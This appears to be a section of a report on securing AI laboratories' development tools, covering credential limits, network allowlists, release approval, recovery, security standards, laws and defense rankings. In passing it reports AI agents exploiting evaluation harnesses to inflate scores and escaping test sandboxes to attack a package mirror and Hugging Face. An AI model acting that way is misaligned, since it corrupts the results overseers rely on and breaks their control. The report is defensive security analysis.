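Trent cites a report by Rubrik, a data security company, in which stealing credentials was the main aim of about 52.5% of software supply-chain incidents. A laboratory can't prevent every theft, but it can reduce the damage a stolen credential can do by limiting how long it works and which actions it permits.

A job can prove its identity to a central service and receive a token for one task, as in trusted publishing. A training job might get permission to read one dataset and write to one checkpoint folder for an hour, then request a new token if it is still running. An evaluation job would be able to read the checkpoint but not replace it.

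The October attack shows why credential lifetime matters. LiteLLM exposed its master key on May 27, and the attacker used it 136 days later. Automatic expiry after 90 days would have prevented this, even though staff forgot to revoke the key. Martin reports that the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials within about four and a half hours of the malicious release. A one-hour token stolen at the start would have expired well before then.

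Short-lived tokens help much less while malware is still running. The October backdoor ran the credential stealer again every hour, so it could have collected each new token as the old one expired. Limiting what each token can do still reduces the damage. LiteLLM's experimental agents only needed to propose code changes, and a token restricted to that task could not have turned off the protections on the release repository.

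The practical drawback is relying on an identity service to issue all these tokens. Long jobs have to renew them, a missing permission can stop a run overnight, and an outage of the service can stop all work. The service is also a valuable target for attackers. On rented machines, staff should also block access to the cloud provider's metadata service unless a program needs it.

### Restricting outgoing connections

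Malware that has found a credential still has to send it out. An outgoing-network allowlist permits connections only to approved destinations. The October stealer sent its data to www.litellm.dev, a domain that looked genuine but did not belong to the project. An allowlist would have blocked the domain even before anyone knew it was malicious, when a list of known malicious addresses would probably not have included it.

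The backdoor is a harder case because it read its server's address from a file on GitHub, which many laboratories have to permit. An allowlist would still have blocked the connection to that server unless the server was also listed. But an attacker who can upload stolen data to an approved service doesn't need another server, so staff should permit particular repositories or storage areas where they can, rather than a whole service. The restrictions also have to cover DNS, because malware can hide data in the domain names it looks up.

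How much work is disrupted by restricting outbound connections to an approved list depends on the machine. A model gateway connects only to its database, a few providers and perhaps a logging service, so its list is short and rarely changes. A release pipeline is nearly as predictable if it gets its packages from a mirror. A researcher's laptop has to reach thousands of websites, so a strict list would cause constant requests for exceptions. A laboratory should start with gateways, pipelines and training clusters, which also hold some of the most valuable credentials.

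### Release approval by two people

An attacker who reaches the release pipeline can pass the malware on to other users or, inside a laboratory, put an altered model into service. Two-person approval is meant to stop an attacker from doing this with one stolen account. LiteLLM required this approval in October, but the attacker met the requirement with two stolen tokens.

Hardware keys make it harder for a remote attacker to satisfy the rule. A hardware key is a small device that stores a private key and signs a request when its owner touches it. Malware that can copy a token from a laptop normally can't copy the private key from the device. The release service should require signatures from two different people's devices, and each signature should cover the hash of the exact file or model to be released. Requiring a hardware key only at login is weaker, because a program can steal the token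 that the login produces.

Hardware keys alone would not have protected LiteLLM, because the owner's token could also remove the approval rule, as Jensen and Wang acknowledge. The release service has to enforce the rule independently of the code repository, and changing the rule should also require two people.

The approval can also fail if both people approve without looking, or if malware on a laptop shows them one file while the device signs another. The approvers should check the hash on a separate machine. The main drawback is delay, since two qualified people have to be available for every release, including an urgent fix at night. Laboratories can limit the delay by requiring two-person approval for published packages, production models and changes to the release process, but not for every experiment.

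### Recovering from a compromise

Recovery takes more than deleting the malicious package. In an earlier campaign, Trent notes, attackers had also installed fake programs and added their own login keys. Staff should take the following steps, with different people working in parallel where possible:

1. Disconnect the affected machines from the network and stop them from building or publishing anything. With the October malware, staff should not check the installed version by running pip, because pip starts Python and Python runs the malware again. They can search the disk for the malicious files instead.
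2. Revoke every credential that the machines could reach, working from a clean computer. Trent advises doing this before a detailed investigation. Staff should begin with owner accounts and any credential that can create others, or the attacker may issue replacements.
3. Save copies of disks and logs. Cornelißen reports LiteLLM's warning that restarting a container or clearing temporary files can destroy evidence, so finding no trace of the malware does not prove that a machine is clean.
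4. Search the logs of cloud services and code repositories for new accounts, changed permissions and large downloads since the malware arrived.
5. Rebuild the machines from an image made before the attack, with locked packages and new credentials.

After revoking a credential, staff should try to use the old one and confirm that it fails. Such a test could have caught LiteLLM's failure to revoke its master key.

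During the October incident, LiteLLM locked its public registries and assumed that the attacker had copied every credential the organization owned. Replacing them all is disruptive, because every system that uses an old key stops until someone supplies a new one. Narrow permissions limit theft and also make recovery easier, because staff can rule out more credentials. Restrictions on outgoing connections have the same benefits. LiteLLM told users to assume theft if the affected machine had internet access, but a laboratory has good reason to replace fewer keys if its network logs show that it blocked every attempt to send credentials out.

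### Which models and results to reproduce

A laboratory also has to decide whether it can trust the models and test results its machines produced during the attack. For each one, staff need to know whether the malicious code could have run on a machine that produced it, and whether an attacker could have used a stolen credential to change it afterwards.

| Situation | What to do |
|---|---|
| The checkpoint predates the attack and matches a hash that the attacker could not have changed | Keep it |
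| The checkpoint predates the attack, but the attacker could have replaced both it and its hash | Compare it with an offline copy, or reproduce it |
| The malware could only read the checkpoint | Keep it, but treat the weights as possibly stolen |
| The malware ran on a machine that trained the model | Return to the last clean checkpoint and repeat the training from there |
| The malware ran in the grader, but the model's answers are intact | Grade the stored answers again on a clean machine |
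| The malware ran where the harness collected the answers | Repeat the evaluation |
| Another model started from a suspect checkpoint or learned from its output | Treat that model as suspect too |

Late discovery makes retraining much more expensive. Suppose a 60-day training run installs a malicious library on day 40, staff discover it on day 50, and the last clean checkpoint is from day 39. Even if the malware was active for only an hour, every later update started from weights it might have changed, so the laboratory has to repeat 11 days of training. If staff had discovered the malware on day 41, the laboratory would have to repeat only two.

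Repeating all the training would be excessive when the evidence points only to theft. The main uncertainty about the October malware is what else the attacker sent through its backdoor. If reliable network logs show that an affected training machine never reached the attacker's server, the laboratory could reasonably keep the model after checking the malware's code and the run's records. If the machine downloaded further code that nobody can recover, staff should repeat the affected training before releasing the model.

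Evaluations usually cost far less to repeat than training, so the threshold for repeating them should be lower. Staff should start with the tests of dangerous abilities whose results led the laboratory to release a model or leave out a safeguard. They should suspend any decision that depended on the old results until the new ones are available.

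## What security standards and laws ask of AI laboratories

A laboratory mostly decides for itself which of these controls to adopt, though some outside documents affect that choice. A few are laws, some are voluntary promises by companies, and most are advice that a laboratory can ignore without penalty. These documents generally cover the theft of model weights in more detail than tampering.

### RAND's five security levels

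*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level corresponds to one of RAND's five grades of attacker and includes all the requirements of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it asks of a development environment |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Check a program's reputation before adopting it; give each account only the access it needs |
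| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Keep weights on servers, never on laptops; follow the general secure-development guide from NIST, the US standards agency |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Restrict the tools that can read weights; have two people approve changes to sensitive code; keep an inventory of all software |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading states | Run only reviewed applications; require SLSA Level 3 for all software |
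| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Keep weights on an isolated network, except for production use; accept software only from in-house developers or extremely reliable suppliers |

RAND based the levels on interviews with 32 experts and a review of published work. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. RAND offers the levels as a rough guide, not a standard, and nobody certifies that a laboratory has reached a given level.

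Some laboratories may not have met even SL2 a year after RAND published it. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker said researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops. This is one person's account, and the speaker expected the practice to decline.

The levels cover only the theft of weights, and RAND explicitly left the integrity of models for other work. One SL3 control would still help against tampering. It has staff keep a read-only master copy of security-critical software and frequently compare the running copies with it. RAND notes that a laboratory could extend this control to the rest of its systems. The comparison would then also catch an altered grader.

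### What SL3 means for debuggers

At SL3, even authorized staff can reach the weights only through interfaces that make copying difficult. RAND points out that popular software for debugging, and for studying how a model works internally, fails this test because it gives its users the full weights. A laboratory has three alternatives:

- **A reviewed service** returns only limited results, such as the model's answer to a prompt. The review has to be careful. A function that reads one weight at a time looks harmless, but someone can call it repeatedly until they have copied the whole model.
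- **An environment with limited output** lets researchers run any code on the weights but restricts how much data can leave. RAND gives an example of 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, copying a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years.
- **An isolated room** lets researchers use any debugger they like, on machines with no outside connections. Nobody may carry storage devices in or out.

The second option needs a limit on total output as well as on each person's. RAND suggests that perhaps 50 approved researchers could each have a quota of one gigabyte a month. Together they could remove 600 gigabytes a year, more than half of a one-terabyte model. RAND's suggested overall limit of 1% a year would allow only 10 gigabytes. An attacker who controlled a debugger that all 50 researchers used could exhaust their quotas without their cooperation. RAND also advises assuming that the useful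 part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the file, partly because a thief could store each weight with less precision.

SL3 also affects how long a laboratory can wait before installing new releases. Under SL3, staff should install critical security updates within two days on personal devices and within seven on production systems. A one-day delay meets both limits, but a week's delay on personal devices would need an exception for critical updates.

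SL4 would be much harder for an AI laboratory to meet. RAND expects popular machine-learning platforms would fail a strict security review because they have so many dependencies. The laboratory would then have to put great effort into securing them or build its own.

### Revisions since 2024

In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the five levels to research ideas, which exist in source code, experimental systems and people's memories as well as in files. Their main principle is compartmentalization, or dividing knowledge so that few people or systems hold a complete idea. An experiment tracker that shows every researcher all runs would conflict with this principle. The third level adds formal classification of information, separated networks and checks on suppliers. The top two levels could require isolated buildings and restrictions on remote work and travel.

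RAND has also become more optimistic about SL5. In 2024 it considered SL5 unattainable and expected that reaching it would require help from national security agencies. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that developers could build SL5 facilities today with proven technology. The two views are compatible because the newer design is for data centers that only run finished models. Researchers developing a model need to change its code and try new tools, which is much harder to allow at SL5. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program to reach SL5.

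*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a March 2026 draft by a nonprofit task force, is the most detailed successor to RAND's original security levels. It is meant to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, and it concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. Unlike RAND's levels, it makes integrity an explicit goal.

The draft puts the most sensitive models in "Weight Enclaves", isolated parts of a network that has no outside connections. Only tested and signed code may run there, which rules out notebooks and other interactive coding tools. A researcher could not, for example, open a debugger on a failing training run and try a fix. Experiments written by AI models would run elsewhere on the network, in confined environments with few permissions.

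The draft also requires staff to screen for hostile content in all outside data that a model might read, including training and evaluation data. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that no current method does this reliably against skilled attackers. They expect later versions to deal more directly with models that try to sabotage research or copy themselves to outside systems.

OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer contributed to the draft, but this does not commit either company to follow it. A less demanding standard may come sooner. A July 2026 workshop agenda from NIST (2026) lists a talk on a "RAND SL3 Standard" and another on a data center security framework from CAISI, the US government's center for AI standards.

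### NIST's advice on secure development

At SL2, RAND requires NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, a guide that applies to any software. NIST extended it to AI in July 2024 with *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A), a profile by Booth, Souppaya and colleagues.

The profile adds tasks for protecting weights, training data and testing data from unauthorized changes as well as unauthorized access. It therefore covers more kinds of tampering than RAND's levels do. P-SSCRM, another security framework, maps the profile's tasks to code review, release integrity, provenance, attestations and security terms in suppliers' contracts. A laboratory that followed these practices would have a basis for checking its harness and training scripts as well as its products.

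NIST had published no newer edition by March 2026, when its publication list still showed the 2024 profile as final. It is revising the parent framework, however, and *There's Still Time to Comment! Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* invited comments on a draft until January 30, 2026. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes another NIST draft, SP 800-239, which analyzes threats to the machines that train and run models. The NIST documents are advisory, and NIST does not inspect laboratories to check whether they follow them.

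### Laws in Europe, California and New York

The European Union's AI Act legally requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for those models and the physical infrastructure behind them. Developers can show compliance by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) or in another way, but following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance.

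Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework for managing severe risks, including security measures. At least once a year after releasing a model, they must assess whether the framework is adequate and whether they have followed it. The code mentions reviewing training data for signs of poisoning or tampering, but only as one possible way to gather information about a risk. HackerOne, which sells security testing and programs that reward people for finding flaws, reports in *The EU’s GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI* that many of its recommendations on both appear in the final text.

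The EU's AI Office checks compliance. Signatories to the Code of Practice must give the office their unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers, which include demanding information and recalling models, were due to begin on August 2, 2026.

California's SB 53 is also binding. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, shows that its main security duty applies to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must publish a framework describing how they protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This wording covers tampering and actions by employees. But the law sets no minimum level of protection,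 and it doesn't mention training code, graders or third-party tools.

Its reporting rule is narrower still. A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but theft or alteration of weights counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A foreign state could therefore steal a frontier model's weights without the laboratory having to report the theft under that clause.

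Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, if the deception clearly raises the risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to elicit it. Lawyers could disagree about whether it would cover OpenAI's July incident. The agents were taking a hacking test, but the test was not designed to make them deceive OpenAI.

The United States Studies Centre (USSC) in Sydney reports that California's attorney general enforces the law through civil penalties. Outsiders may find it hard to spot violations because companies can remove details from their published frameworks to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity. Companies must describe the kind of information they removed and keep the full version for five years. The AI Office automatically receives the full version, so it is better placed to judge a company's security.

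New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. When it was still a bill, *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, praised it for requiring reasonable cybersecurity protections, which would give the public some recourse against a careless company. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) describes duties much like California's. Developers above the same revenue threshold must publish safety frameworks, but they have only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

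None of these three regimes relies mainly on independent auditors. Illinois will be the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

### What the laboratories have promised

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a policy that links a model's abilities to the safeguards it needs. In the early versions, security mainly meant protecting weights from theft. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for strong protection against non-state attackers and some protection against states once its models became dangerous enough. Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, described its first step above ordinary corporate security as roughly equivalent to RAND's SL3.

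The companies have since revised these policies, and they made their more specific promises about development tools after incidents. OpenAI's August 2026 plan covers package mirrors, outgoing connections and the containment of evaluations. Anthropic has asked outside testers to verify a sandbox's isolation before each test, and it suspended live internet access for its own evaluations. Google's comparable public statement, its October account of the misapplied penalty, concerned a training error rather than an attack.

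The companies mostly check these promises themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that all three policies stated an intention to explore oversight by boards or third parties, which is weaker than committing to accept it. METR independently reviewed the Hugging Face incident, but did not review OpenAI's planned repairs.

SB 53 makes some of these promises enforceable, because a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes. If a developer promises two-person approval for changes to training code and then doesn't require it, it could be breaking the law. That risk may discourage companies from making such specific promises. A company can also weaken its framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

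### What each document covers

"Not specific" in the table means that a general security duty might apply, but the document does not single out the problem.

| Document | Status and who checks | Theft of weights | Tampering with training code | Tampering with evaluations | Third-party tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's levels (2024) | Advice; nobody | Yes | Outside its scope, though some controls help | Outside its scope | Yes |
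| SL5 draft (2026) | Advice; nobody | Yes | Yes, for code that runs near the weights | Partly, by screening evaluation data | Yes |
| NIST SP 800-218A (2024) | Advice; nobody | Yes | Yes | Partly, by protecting test data | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Voluntary route to meeting a binding law; the AI Office | Yes | Mentions training data, not code | Not specific | Not specific |
| California's SB 53 | Binding; the attorney general | Yes, if unreleased | Only changes to unreleased weights | No | Not specific |
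| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from 2027; the state | Yes, through general cybersecurity | Not specific | Not specific | Not specific |
| OpenAI's August 2026 plan | Voluntary; OpenAI | Partly, by limiting outgoing connections | No | Contains the model, but does not protect the grader | Yes, for shared services |
| Anthropic's 2026 testing rules | Voluntary; Anthropic | No | No | Contains the model, but does not protect the grader | No |
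| Google DeepMind's first framework (2024) | Voluntary; Google DeepMind | Yes | Not specific | Not specific | Only through RAND's SL3 |

The evaluations column is the weakest, even though the laws depend on evaluation results. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. If an attacker altered a grader and the laboratory unknowingly published the false score, the exception would probably apply. So although the law encourages laboratories to report their results honestly, it gives them little reason to check those results for tampering.

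## Ranking the threats and the defenses

Laws and standards leave most security choices to the laboratory, which can't adopt every defense at once. Ranking defenses by incident counts favors those against theft, because most known cases involve theft. A laboratory that bases release decisions on its tools also has to consider rarer attacks that could do more damage to those decisions.

### A method for ranking

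Each threat gets four scores from 1 to 4. Higher scores are worse, so an attack that needs no prior access gets a 4 for access.

| Score | Observed frequency | Access required | Consequence for safety decisions | Difficulty of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Experiments only | A researcher's access, plus detailed knowledge of private code | Staff still judge the model correctly | Work visibly fails |
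| 2 | A few public cases | A researcher's access to training jobs or results | Staff lose a result but know they have lost it | Ordinary monitoring or an outsider finds it |
| 3 | Repeated cases at several organizations | A place inside a test sandbox | Staff misjudge some aspect of a model | Staff need a check designed for it |
| 4 | New cases every month | None | Staff could release a dangerous model as safe | The usual tests may all pass |

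In a range such as 1–3, the lower score reflects what the public evidence shows, and the upper score reflects what it can't rule out. This report ranks the threats separately by frequency and by consequence, using the lower end of each range. A sum of the four scores would mean little, because one point of frequency isn't equivalent to one point of consequence. Access breaks ties in frequency, and difficulty of detection breaks ties in consequence. The scores and the later ratings of defenses are editorial judgments, and none comes from a cited study.

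### What incident counts measure

*Software Supply Chain Threat Landscape 2026*, a report from Rubrik (Malik, 2026), found credential theft in 176 of 335 incidents, or about 52.5%. This is the source of the claim that credential theft was the main aim in that share of incidents, but the figure measures only how often theft occurred. An incident could belong to several categories, and their shares add up to about 158%. Rubrik collected 461 incidents from January 1 to July 28, 2026, and the 335 are those in which it could identify at least one attack behavior. Any number of the other 126 could have involved theft, so the share among all 461 is between 38% and 66%.

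Even at the low end of the range, credential theft is common. However, none of Malik's six categories of behavior covers an altered model or a false test result, so his percentages would not reflect such attacks even if they had happened.

Two other findings are compatible with Malik's because they measure different things. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), weaknesses in how organizations manage accounts and logins played a material role in almost 90% of its investigations. That figure covers what helped attackers, not what they stole. Help Net Security's *Software vulnerabilities push credential abuse aside in cloud intrusions* reports that software flaws have become the leading way into cloud systems, but an attacker can enter through a flaw and then steal credentials.

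Growth rates are even less consistent. ReversingLabs' *Software Supply Chain Security Report 2026* (2026) found a 73% rise in malicious open-source packages in 2025. *Batten Down Your Packages*, a Google guide by Vanderlee and Carrera (2026), gives a rise of 1,444% between 2024 and 2025, citing Open Source Security Foundation figures. Changes in what people look for and report could explain much of the gap. The frequency score therefore has only four broad steps.

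### Comparing defenses across attacks

*Closing the Chain* (Hamer, Hines and colleagues, 2025) systematically compared defenses using three well-known attacks. In the SolarWinds attack, malware altered the company's software during the build. Log4j, a widely used logging library, had an accidental flaw that attackers exploited. In the XZ Utils attack, someone spent more than two years gaining the trust of the compression tool's maintainer and then added a backdoor.

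The researchers read 106 reports on these attacks and identified 114 techniques that the attackers had used. They then matched the techniques with 73 security tasks from ten frameworks, including SLSA and NIST's Secure Software Development Framework. They produced candidate matches in four ways: from existing mappings between frameworks, from a language model, from the defenses that MITRE already lists for each technique, and from recommendations in the reports. They generally kept a match if at least three of the four methods agreed on it. Each task's score is

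number of attacks in which it helps × number of techniques it counters

Role-based access control, which gives people only the permissions their job requires, counters 30 techniques across all three attacks and therefore scores 90. The ten highest scores were:

| Task | Score |
|---|---|
| Role-based access control | 90 |
| System monitoring | 87 |
| Boundary protection, such as firewalls | 75 |
| Monitoring changes to configuration settings | 33 |
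| Automated scanning of development environments | 27 |
| Updating dependencies | 18 |
| Security design review | 18 |
| Controlling where information can flow | 15 |
| Protecting stored information | 12 |
| Fixing vulnerabilities in order of risk | 12 |

Most of these are ordinary security measures that apply to any computer system. They rank highly because the formula gives higher scores to tasks that cover many attack techniques. It doesn't measure how well a task works or how often attackers use a technique. The SolarWinds attack also has a large influence on the ranking, since its attackers used 94 of the 114 techniques.

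Multi-factor authentication, for example, scores only 4 because it counters two techniques in two attacks. Yet *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* (Filippo Valsorda, 2025) found that phishing was the initial cause of five of the 18 compromises it covered, which tied it with release workflows that outsiders could trigger as the most common confirmed cause. A login method that resists phishing would counter only one technique, but attackers use that technique often.

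Hamer and colleagues also found three useful tasks missing from all ten frameworks: funding open-source projects, scanning development environments automatically, and arranging in advance to share information with other organizations during an incident. The last task matters for package attacks because registries depend on outside help. For example, PyPI received 13 user reports about the March LiteLLM malware.

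SLSA contained only 7–9% of the tasks that would have helped in the three attacks, compared with 51–59% for NIST's framework. The gap exists partly because SLSA concentrates on how software is built. The researchers attribute SLSA's low figure to tasks it dropped in version 1.0, and version 1.2 has since added requirements for source code. A laboratory should still not treat a high SLSA level as a complete security program.

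By contrast, *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption* (2025) recommends giving priority to defenses against malicious components and tampered builds. It draws on interviews with 61 practitioners at nine organizations, where those defenses were at an early stage. The most widely adopted measures were ones the organizations had introduced before they began to focus on the supply chain. The two recommendations are compatible if a laboratory chooses between them based on the defenses it already has. One with poor access control should fix that first, while one with good access control may gain more from a package mirror.

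### The threats in two orders

| Threat | Frequency | Access | Consequence | Detection | Rank by frequency | Rank by consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of credentials | 4 | 4 | 1–4 | 2–3 | 1 | 7 |
| A model exploits the harness to raise its score | 4 | 3 | 2–4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Misuse of computers or model accounts | 3–4 | 4 | 1 | 1–2 | 3 | 8 |
| A model gets out of its test environment | 3 | 3 | 2–3 | 2–3 | 4 | 4 |
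| Theft of private code, data or weights | 2–3 | 2–4 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Disruption of training | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1–2 | 6 | 5 |
| A person lowers a dangerous-ability score | 1–3 | 2 | 4 | 3–4 | 7 | 1 |
| A tampered tool adds a hidden behavior | 1–3 | 1–2 | 3–4 | 4 | 8 | 2 |

Credential theft ranks first for frequency because it needs no access to the laboratory and one malicious release can reach thousands of machines. Incident databases record a whole campaign as one incident, but a model can exploit a harness many times in a day, so score inflation would probably rank first if individual events were counted.

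A falsified score on a test for dangerous abilities ranks first for consequence because the release decision depends on that score. A hidden behavior could do as much harm, but it ranks slightly lower because the attacker first has to make it survive training. Stolen weights rank low only because this column concerns what staff believe about a model. A thief could run the stolen model without safeguards, which may be worse for the public than a wrong test result.

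The consequences of credential theft vary more than those of any other threat in the table. An attacker who steals a token that can only read test results can't use it to change them, but one who steals a token that can edit the grader could carry out the most serious threat in the table. The laboratory controls which of these tokens an attacker can find.

### Seven defenses against seven cases

The next two tables rate defenses from the point of view of a laboratory that used the affected tool, assuming each defense worked as intended. "Prevents" means that the hostile code or forbidden action would not have started. "Limits" means that it would have started but done less harm or ended sooner.

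| Case | Fixed versions and a delay | Provenance and hash checks | Narrow, expiring credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Inspector flaw | No effect: the genuine release had the flaw | No effect: the genuine release had the flaw | Limits: the attacker gets only what the account can reach |
| LiteLLM, March | Prevents: PyPI blocked the release within hours | Limits: works only if earlier releases had provenance | Limits: the malware finds less to steal |
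| LiteLLM, October | Prevents: PyPI blocked the release within hours | No effect: the real pipeline signed the release | Limits: the malware can take new tokens, but each permits little |
| Cursor extension | Limits: machines with an approved copy need no new download | Prevents: the file differed from the Open VSX copy | Limits: the laptop holds fewer useful keys |
| ByteDance | No effect: the case concerns internal code | Limits: records help to trace the changes | Limits: an intern can alter fewer jobs |
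| BenchJack's findings | No effect: the genuine benchmarks had the flaws | No effect: a valid record can contain a false score | Limits: agents lose permissions they don't need |
| OpenAI incident | No effect: the agents attacked the mirror itself | Limits: exposes the replaced test image | Limits: runs no longer share one mirror account |

| Case | Isolation and outgoing restrictions | Two-person control of changes | Separate grading and rechecks | Monitoring that can stop a job |
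|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Inspector flaw | Limits: stolen data is harder to send out | Limits: one laptop can't change shared code | No effect: no score is involved | Limits: can reveal an unexpected program |
| LiteLLM, March | Limits: blocks the imitation domain | Limits: one stolen account can't release a model | No effect: the known losses are secrets | Limits: the runaway processes were conspicuous |
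| LiteLLM, October | Limits: blocks the imitation domain | Limits: one stolen account can't release a model | No effect: the known losses are secrets | Limits: the malware repeated its theft every hour |
| Cursor extension | Limits: blocks the tunnel to the attacker | Limits: one laptop can't change shared code | No effect: no score is involved | Limits: the malware retried the tunnel every minute |
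| ByteDance | No effect: the intern worked inside the company | Prevents: if reviewers saw and understood the code | No effect: the case concerns disrupted jobs | Limits: could shorten the alleged two months |
| BenchJack's findings | Limits: agents can't fetch answers online | No effect: reviewers can miss the same flaws | Prevents: most attacks on the grader, but not weak tests | Limits: shows how an agent passed |
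| OpenAI incident | Prevents: an offline mirror offers no way out | No effect: the agents didn't use approved routes | No effect: the agents attacked other systems | Prevents: if staff act on the first alerts |

The ratings for ByteDance are the least certain, because public accounts don't explain how the intern's alleged changes reached the training jobs. The tables omit authentication on local tools. It would have stopped most attacks on the Inspector but none of the other cases, and it takes so little effort to add that a laboratory needn't rank it.

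Narrow credentials and monitoring help in all seven cases, and isolation helps in six. These three defenses closely match the three tasks that Hamer and colleagues ranked highest in their study of different attacks. This agreement only modestly supports the ranking, because counting cases favors broadly useful defenses, as their formula does. Separate grading helps in only one case, but it most directly protects the measurements used in a release decision.

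Narrow credentials, two-person control, isolation and monitoring do well in both rankings because each helps against stolen credentials as well as against tampering or a model that escapes its test environment. Monitoring helps only if it covers the right systems. OpenAI says it already monitored models' written reasoning in many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not in the evaluations from which its agents broke into Hugging Face.

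Fixed versions with a delay belong mainly to the frequency ranking. They prevented nothing in the cases that concern training and evaluation.

### How hidden tampering could change the ranking

The ranking by frequency includes only attacks that somebody discovered. A mass theft is fairly easy to discover, because many people receive the malware and some of them examine it. Vanderlee and Carrera observe that malicious open-source packages are usually exposed much sooner than attacks on a vendor's own code or update system. Such attacks on vendors remain rare and are mostly used to spy on a few chosen targets. SolarWinds distributed altered software from February 2020, and nobody exposed the attack until December. The altered updates for the text editor Notepad++ went unnoticed for about six months in 2025.

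Some attacks have been discovered largely by luck. Cox's *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security* describes how the engineer Andres Freund found the XZ backdoor after noticing that a login program was using more processing power than normal. More careful attackers might not have left that sign.

Some tampering has obvious results. Vanderlee and Carrera describe a case in which North Korean attackers compromised a developer's machine at a cryptocurrency company and altered the company's software to change one customer's transactions, and about $1.4 billion disappeared. A false evaluation score causes no such visible loss, so the laboratory may never have a reason to investigate.

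A simple calculation shows how much the lack of public cases proves. Suppose that k attacks have successfully altered a model or an evaluation, and that each has an independent probability d of becoming public. The probability that none has become public is

(1 − d)ᵏ

If each attack has a 50% chance (d) of becoming public, the chance that five attacks would all stay unknown to the public is only about 3%, so having no public cases would be good evidence that such attacks are rare. If d is 5%, there would still be a 5% chance of having no public cases after 58 attacks.

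Credential theft probably still ranks first across the software industry. Suppose tampering were as common as the 176 thefts in Malik's data. There would be at least a 5% chance of seeing no public case only if d, the chance that any one case becomes public, were below about 1.7%. The ranking is much less certain for frontier laboratories. There are only a few of them, and the public knows of only a few thefts from them, so a handful of hidden tampering cases could reverse the order. The upper scores of 3 for the two kinds of tampering allow for this.

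Hidden cases don't affect the ranking by consequence, but they do affect how much a laboratory should spend acting on it. A laboratory can estimate d, the share of attacks it detects, by having a small team secretly plant harmless alterations in copies of its graders and training code. If staff find only two out of ten, having no known attacks is weak evidence that none occurred. Even finding all ten is consistent with missing about a quarter of similar attacks, and a skilled attacker would hide the changes better than the team did.

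### A program for a small research group

Suppose a group has ten researchers and no security staff, and mostly studies models that others have trained. It should begin with cheap measures against common attacks:

1. Use hardware keys or passkeys for email, code hosting, package registries and cloud accounts. Passkeys are login keys stored on a device that work only on the genuine site. Valsorda notes that phishing succeeded against a maintainer who used one-time codes from an app.
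2. Lock package versions and wait three days before installing new ones. The Python installer uv can enforce a rolling delay, and in April PyPI expected pip 26.1 to add one. Version 12 of npm also turns off installation scripts by default.
3. Require a person to approve changes to lock files. GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning* describes a coding agent that updated one in a machine-learning experiment and so installed the malicious LiteLLM release. The company wasn't monitoring that project and noticed only because of an unusual load on the system.
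4. Remove publishing tokens and owner accounts from laptops, and make the remaining tokens expire. Vanderlee and Carrera suggest a limit of seven days for personal tokens. A small group may find a month more practical.
5. Run coding agents, unfamiliar models and benchmarks on a disposable machine that holds no valuable credentials. Turn on authentication in notebooks and other local tools.
6. Before publishing a score, submit empty answers to the harness, read a sample of the passing runs, and grade the stored answers again on a clean machine.

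A group that mainly produces safety evaluations should move the sixth step to the top, because other people may base release decisions on the group's results.

### A program for a frontier laboratory

A frontier laboratory needs all of those measures too, and can apply most of them centrally. Its own program should start with whatever could change a model or a release decision:

1. List every account, token and service that can alter weights, training code, graders, score thresholds or approval rules. Remove most of these permissions, and require two people with hardware keys for the rest. If someone changes an approval rule, alert a person who is awake and can stop the release.
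2. Isolate tests of dangerous abilities, including the package mirror and every other service they use. Give each run its own credentials, monitor all evaluations, and let the staff on duty stop one without asking permission. Doing this late is expensive: at the end of August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold while the company checked its safeguards.
3. Move the graders for release decisions out of the agent's environment, sign the results, and regrade the failures when a score falls just below a threshold.
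4. Enforce locked versions, delays and provenance checks through a package mirror, including for experimental projects.
5. Restrict outgoing connections, starting with model gateways, release pipelines and training clusters.
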